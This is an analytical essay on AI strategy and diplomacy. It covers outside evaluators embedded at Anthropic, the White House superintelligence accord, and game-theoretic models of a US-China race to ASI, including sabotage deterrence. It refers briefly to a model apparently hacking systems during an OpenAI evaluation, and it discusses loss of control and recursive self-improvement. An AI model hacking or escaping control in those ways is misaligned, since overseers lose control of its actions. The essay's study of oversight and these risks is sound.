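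The most demanding continuing commitment is to let in outside evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-level access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has six people, who get company hardware, office space and permission to publish without prior approval.

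Anthropic can still redact some kinds of information from what METR publishes, such as customer data and details of model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the contents, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators and reports that SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

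Outside evaluators working inside an AI company can see problems that a test of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research, an evaluation firm, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that much depends on the procedures around the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an evaluation inside OpenAI, supports its argument.

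This is an installment cost, because every month METR might publish something embarrassing. It also ties Anthropic's hands a little, because it would be hard to quietly expel six people who have permission to publish. By December, though, Zvi wrote that the pledge had "not entirely survived contact with reality", since the laboratories had intellectual property to protect and were not giving evaluators everything an employee could see. He still thought they were doing a good thing.

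Rival firms may find METR's reports quite convincing. The reports are less useful to Beijing, which has no evaluator of its own taking part and would have to trust an American nonprofit. Anthropic also says it can't publish commercially sensitive information about its computing and training, which is what a foreign government would most want in order to judge how far ahead the company is.

### The White House accord

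On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

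Each company agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor and no single method of testing, so a company can choose its own auditor and, within limits, how it is tested. That makes the accord a weak way of tying hands, though a company that dropped its auditor after signing beside the president would have to explain why.

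The wording matters more to foreigners. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This addresses the Hugging Face problem but leaves out intentional hacking, which worries a rival state's security service at least as much.

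The table classifies the main commitments by their costs.

| Commitment | Kind of cost | Who could notice a breach | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Tying hands | Anyone who reads the policy | Weakened in February |
| Anthropic's promise to stop if safe building proves impossible | None yet | Anthropic's own staff | Made in November |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Sunk | Mainly OpenAI's staff | Largest planned run resumed in August, wider pause announced in September |
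| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Installment | METR, which can publish | Running since October, with disputed limits on access |
| White House accord | Tying hands, weakly | Auditors the companies choose | Voluntary |

Amodei now wants Congress to turn commitments like these into law. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A company gives up more by lobbying for rules that would bind it than by writing its own policy, but it gives up little if the bill never passes. Companies can also do only the minimum a law requires. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy a California safety law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

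### When a company looks like an arm of the state

All these commitments depend on the listener seeing the company as separate from its government, and some foreign observers don't. The Chinese military researchers in Xiao's 2025 study tied AlphaGo to American state power, although DeepMind was based in London and the program played a board game. The study covers one group of specialists' views of one system, so it can't establish what China's leaders believe about Anthropic or OpenAI today. But if those leaders think the same way, a company's promise would reassure them about as much as a promise from one department of the American government.

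American companies reason about China in much the same way. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as "under the jurisdiction and control of the Chinese Communist Party" and says the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It warns that a regime that controls a model could field a new military capability in weeks, a concern a Chinese officer could also raise about Washington.

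The companies have given such an officer some evidence that they act as an arm of the state. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, and removed the promise from its principles in February 2025. The president and six technology executives signed the accord. But Amodei called for a slowdown in September and Trump refused, and an arm of the state does not normally disagree with the president like this. Annoying a president is a real risk for a company, so the disagreement was more credible evidence of independence than the essay alone. The Global Times still read the essay as American strategy.

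A company can do little by itself to reassure a rival government. Suppose, hypothetically, that officials in Beijing see a 0.4 chance that Washington would exploit a decisive lead, and an independent 0.2 chance that the leading company would do similar harm through its own carelessness or ambition. The chance of at least one of these is 1 - (0.6 × 0.8), or 0.52. If the company proved beyond doubt that it was harmless, the chance would fall only to 0.40.

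The company could do more if it were able to refuse its government. If Washington depended on one developer with an even chance of refusing, the 0.40 would fall to 0.20. If Washington could turn to four developers, each with an independent even chance of refusing, it would find a willing one 94 per cent of the time, and the figure would fall only to 0.375. One company's willingness to refuse would therefore do little to protect Washington's rival unless the other companies couldn't supply what it does.

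Of Amodei's five proposals, the speed limit on self-improving AI might reassure Beijing even if Beijing thought every American company obeyed Washington. Rapid self-improvement is the main reason to expect a sudden, decisive lead, and a law against it would bind all companies, willing or not. Chinese officials would still need some way to check that the companies complied. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls, so China would lack the chips to catch up while the Americans slowed down. He framed the speed limit as regulation for AI developers, so Congress would have to decide whether it also covered a laboratory run by the Pentagon.

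## Whether to persuade a rival that the stakes are high

A government that fears losing the competition over AI has to decide whether it wants its rival to share that fear. Some specialists would try to convince the rival that the technology is extremely dangerous, so that both sides hold back. Others don't trust persuasion to work and would threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Some would make more modest claims about AI, and Sarah Kreps argues for moving faster and more openly, so that both sides soon know where they stand.

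Whether to persuade a rival that the stakes are high depends partly on which stakes it would come to believe in. Belief in a large prize for the winner would push it to build more arms, while belief in a disaster that would hit both sides would push it toward restraint.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who want the United States to race to build artificial superintelligence, or ASI, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind such a race:

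1. ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what ASI would mean.

They argue that the same assumptions make the race ruinous. A rival that understood ASI would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Only a very sudden leap in AI ability could outmatch every other military, and it would leave engineers little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the engineers succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over American courts and voters as over foreign armies.

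Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. It could hide the project, but its data centres and energy use would reveal it. China could believe that it might win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety. Or China could fail to grasp what ASI means, but then, they say, the United States would have no reason to race. That doesn't follow, because Washington might race now for fear that China will understand the stakes later. If so, China's low estimate of the stakes is preventing war, and persuading China that they are high would remove that protection.

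They call the resulting situation a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State builds | 2 | 1 |

The paper's printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, but its argument requires the order used here. A state that expects its rival to hold back prefers 10 to 2, and a state that expects its rival to build prefers 1 to 0. Advocates of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by building regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer that neither built.

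In a trust dilemma with these payoffs, a state has reason to hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise could change a state's payoffs when its survival is at stake, so they look to verification, which shows each side what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. They think an ASI project would be easier to recognise than military AI in general, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far fewer chips.

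Another example requires far more trust. The United States is close to building ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The low figure of 11 per cent comes from a table in which mutual restraint is worth five times as much as building alone. A state that thinks it has almost won will not value mutual restraint that highly.

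*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, works out when each kind of game applies. Suppose winning is worth W, a disaster that kills or disempowers everyone costs D, and q is the chance that whoever wins causes the disaster. Mutual restraint becomes stable once q passes W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 per cent if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if the two are equal. A commenter objected that some leaders might value winning more highly than this, for example because they hoped ASI would save them from ageing.

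The loss from coming second affects how much trust a state needs, although it does not appear in this formula, because a state can't come second to a rival that isn't building. Suppose q is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth −9. A state that would lose 1 by coming second will hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too, while a state that would lose 9 has to be at least 80 per cent sure. A government that convinces its rival that defeat would be catastrophic therefore makes the rival harder to reassure, even if both sides dread the technology. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the worst version of this, a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are even more afraid of the other side getting it first.

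### When the two sides hold different estimates

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, presents a model that makes it easy to give the two sides different estimates. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers accidents, misuse and war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

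If the gain from accelerating, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where both can keep to the baseline, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to. The model also implies, though the paper does not state it, that a country will keep to the baseline if its confidence that the other will do so is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. When that fraction is above 1, the country will accelerate however much it trusts the other.

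Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same estimates, and list differing perceptions as a subject for future work. In the following invented example, both sides think x is 0.25, c is 10 and coming second is worth 20, but the builder thinks coming first is worth 100 and the rival thinks it is worth only 30. The builder's payoff comes first in each cell, and each payoff is calculated from that side's own estimates.

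| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Builder keeps to baseline | 60, 25 | 30, 17.5 |
| Builder accelerates | 70, 12.5 | 50, 15 |

Suppose each side assumes the other sees the same stakes. The builder expects the rival to accelerate whatever the builder does, because the builder would do so in its place. The rival sees that accelerating against a restrained opponent would cut its payoff from 25 to 17.5, and assumes the same is true for the builder. It therefore expects the builder to show restraint, and keeps to the baseline itself.

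When the builder accelerates, the rival calculates that the builder has given up 7.5 and gained nothing, and concludes that the builder must be foolish or hiding its purpose. The rival then accelerates too, because that gives it 15 instead of 12.5. The builder takes this as proof that the rival was always going to race. Each side has drawn a conclusion about the other's character from what was only a disagreement about AGI.

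Mutual understanding does not prevent acceleration while one side thinks the prize is worth the danger. If the rival had known the builder's estimate from the start, it would have understood the builder better but accelerated at once. The builder would still have accelerated even if it had known the rival's estimate, because it prefers 70 to 60.

The next table uses the trust rule to show what persuasion would do. The shared cost represents the danger, and it rises from 10 to 30 for anyone who becomes convinced of the danger.

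| What changes | Confidence the builder needs | Confidence the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No amount is enough | 25% |
| The rival accepts the builder's view of the prize | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| Only the rival becomes convinced of the danger | No amount is enough | 8% |
| Both become convinced of the danger | 67% | 8% |
| Both become convinced of the danger, and the rival also accepts the builder's view of the prize | 67% | 67% |

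Convincing the rival of the danger achieves nothing if the builder is not convinced too, because the builder will accelerate anyway and the rival will follow. A government that warns others about AI while hurrying to build it is in roughly this position. Once both sides fear the danger, restraint is possible, but a rival that also believes in the prize needs eight times as much trust to hold back as one that does not.

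Builders usually defend their programmes by claiming that losing would be catastrophic, and this claim does harm too. If the rival still valued coming first at 30 but came to value coming second at 5 instead of 20, the confidence it needed would rise from 25 to 63 per cent.

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also matter. In a second version of the model, the countries invest round after round, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Suppose accelerating gives a country a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives, but the baseline pace earns it 2 more in every round before then. The country will hold back if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 17 per cent. Persuading such a rival that AGI is close would remove its reason to hold back. The example assumes careful development earns more before AGI arrives, which is doubtful when customers want the newest model.

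Abraham and colleagues also consider strategies that depend on past behaviour, such as both sides accelerating permanently once either does. This can keep both countries at the baseline if careful development brings large benefits and AGI is distant enough, but only if each can detect what the other is doing.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repetition. In Root's simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. Both RAND papers therefore suggest that a builder hoping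 for restraint should talk about shared dangers rather than what the winner will get.

### Threatening the rival's projects

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors think the argument over assurances is mostly irrelevant. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and that no rival would believe a promise not to do so. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances. They also argue that rivals can act against this threat, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

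Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states will threaten each other's projects anyway and should do so in an orderly way. Each state would explain what would provoke it, start with mild sabotage and escalate in steps. The main trigger would be recursive self-improvement without people involved, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They leave room for some reassurance, since the more stable versions of this arrangement include inspections, but they expect states to accept inspections only under pressure.

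Critics objected that governments might not see the stakes clearly enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. Their reply explains why Beijing might have the means to sabotage an American project, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders would risk retaliation, especially if, as Mazarr reports, their experts see no decisive moment coming.

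A rival that sees lower stakes has less reason to carry out a threat of sabotage. Suppose the rival expects to lose 8 from sabotage, mostly through the risk of retaliation, and sees a 0.4 chance that a successful builder would exploit its lead. If the rival would lose 100 from exploitation, its expected loss from waiting is 40, so it would carry out the threat. If it would lose only 10, its expected loss from waiting is 4, so it would not.

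For the threat of sabotage to work, the builder must also prefer giving up to risking sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state loses much the same thing whether it halts its project or has it sabotaged. If the builder values success at 100 and thinks sabotage would stop it 80 per cent of the time, carrying on is worth 20 and halting is worth nothing. To deter the builder, sabotage would have to do more than 25 in extra damage. If the builder valued success at 10, anything over 2.5 would be enough. The threat is therefore weakest when the builder sees enormous stakes and the rival sees small ones. It would be stronger if the rival came to share the builder's view, so a rival that wants to deter has a reason to sound more frightened than it is.

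Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because the builder might choose less risky methods and would have to spend money on protection. They also say that a builder that ignores warnings and hardens its facilities would confirm its "belligerent intentions". That inference is weak, because a state seeking only security would also protect its data centres from sabotage. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI industry more resilient to avoid a war. If Washington took their advice while Beijing followed Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, Beijing could mistake a precaution for a bid for domination.

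Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply to critics who say their scheme would create a dangerous standoff. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack a superintelligence project with or without the scheme, and that clear warnings are better than surprise. This is a serious point if the first premise is true, but Mazarr disputes that premise. He also argues that they misread the Cold War, in which peace came from neither side being able to strike first successfully, not from a standing threat to do so.

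### Claiming less

Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation suggests that a decisive advantage is unlikely. If so, the builder could tell its rival. Fear of domination can be enough to provoke a preventive attack, as Patell and Guest also recognise, so correcting a rival's exaggerated view of the stakes could prevent a war.

The builder would have some good arguments that the stakes are limited. Mazarr notes that scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to produce new goods before an advantage in AI becomes an advantage in anything else. He thinks that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Different methods may also succeed in different areas, which makes it less likely that one country will lead in everything.

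A builder that expected a decisive lead would give the same assurances as one that expected ordinary profits, to keep its rival calm, so the rival will look at how fast the builder is moving. Suppose the rival starts with even odds that the builder expects a decisive lead, and that such a builder would build at full speed 90 per cent of the time. If a builder that expected ordinary profits would do so only 30 per cent of the time, seeing full speed raises the rival's suspicion from 50 to 75 per cent. If AI is so profitable that an ordinary business would build at full speed 70 per cent of the time, the suspicion rises to only 56 per cent.

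A state can build fast and still credibly claim that the stakes are modest, as long as its spending makes commercial sense. A large, secret government programme would be much harder to square with that claim. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman think the United States can pursue its more common aim, staying ahead in technology generally, without racing to ASI. If Congress funded the commission's proposal, Beijing would have little reason to believe an American speech that called AI just another industry.

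The claim is also more convincing when an official makes it at home, because playing down AI there may lose them part of their budget.

Modest claims also take away the builder's best excuse for its buildup. If AI then improved suddenly, the rival might decide the earlier modesty had been a trick and become suspicious when it had the most to fear.

The builder can play down the prize without playing down the danger. Fearon, for example, plays down conquest but not the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons. In the worked example, a rival that saw a small prize and a large danger needed only 8 per cent confidence to hold back. Katzke and Futerman would reply that an AI too weak to defeat an army would also do less harm if it escaped control. That is probably true of the very worst outcomes, but a released pathogen could be catastrophic for both countries without giving either an advantage.

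A government that isn't sure how high the stakes are can also prepare without settling the question. Frelinger and Mueller call for measures that would avert disaster whatever course AI takes, without aiming to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy doesn't require the rival to believe anything in particular about AGI.

### A faster race in the open

Kreps argues for speed because she thinks a long, uncertain approach to AGI is dangerous. In Kreps and colleagues, she compares that period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If progress were quicker and rivals could see it, she argues, they would form similar expectations sooner and make fewer mistakes. This openness would cover test results, model disclosures and computing capacity, but not designs.

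Kreps also thinks AGI could calm crises by forecasting how sanctions or a blockade might lead to escalation. Governments and companies would build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them and report their forecasts. If the forecasts were similar, diplomats would have a shared starting point. She admits that such systems could repeat their makers' mistaken assumptions, and that leaders might treat the results as neutral truth. An American system that assumed Beijing was greedy could make that assumption seem scientific.

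Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry cut corners. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. He adds that outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. Speed also leaves diplomats less time. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious damage before people can step in.

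Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so she sees speed as a way to shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage forecasts 2027, which leaves hardly any such period to shorten.

Even with a long period, speed helps only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose ten uncertain years each carry a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous miscalculation, for a total risk of 9.6 per cent. Shortening the period to three years lowers the total to 5.9 per cent if the yearly risk doubles, but raises it to 14.3 per cent if the yearly risk grows fivefold. The totals are equal if the yearly risk becomes about 3.3 times as high. Nobody has measured how much haste raises the yearly risk for AI, though Brundage's examples of corner-cutting suggest that the increase would not be small.

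Kreps's case for openness doesn't depend on her case for speed, and combining openness with speed could work badly. In a fast race, a sceptical rival alarmed by test scores would have little time to adjust. Shared expectations are also not enough to produce restraint, since Abraham and colleagues find that two countries will both race if they agree that the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks. Openness would do more for restraint if both sides saw evidence about accidents and failed safeguards as well as ability.

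Kreps also accepts that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. She suggests revealing a little at a time and checking each step. The volume's editors ask whether competition would make even this gradual openness less likely, and the secrecy around unreleased models gives some reason to think it would.

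Brundage would rather start with rules that both countries have reasons to want, and then build ways to check compliance. He suggests that humans keep oversight of AI, that the five to ten most capable projects meet a minimum standard of security, and that developers limit AI help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Before inspectors could verify much, the two sides could announce major new models in advance, visit each other's laboratories and do joint research on safety. None of this requires them to agree about decisive strategic advantage. A rival that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy still has reason to want the other side's best hacking tools kept away from criminals.
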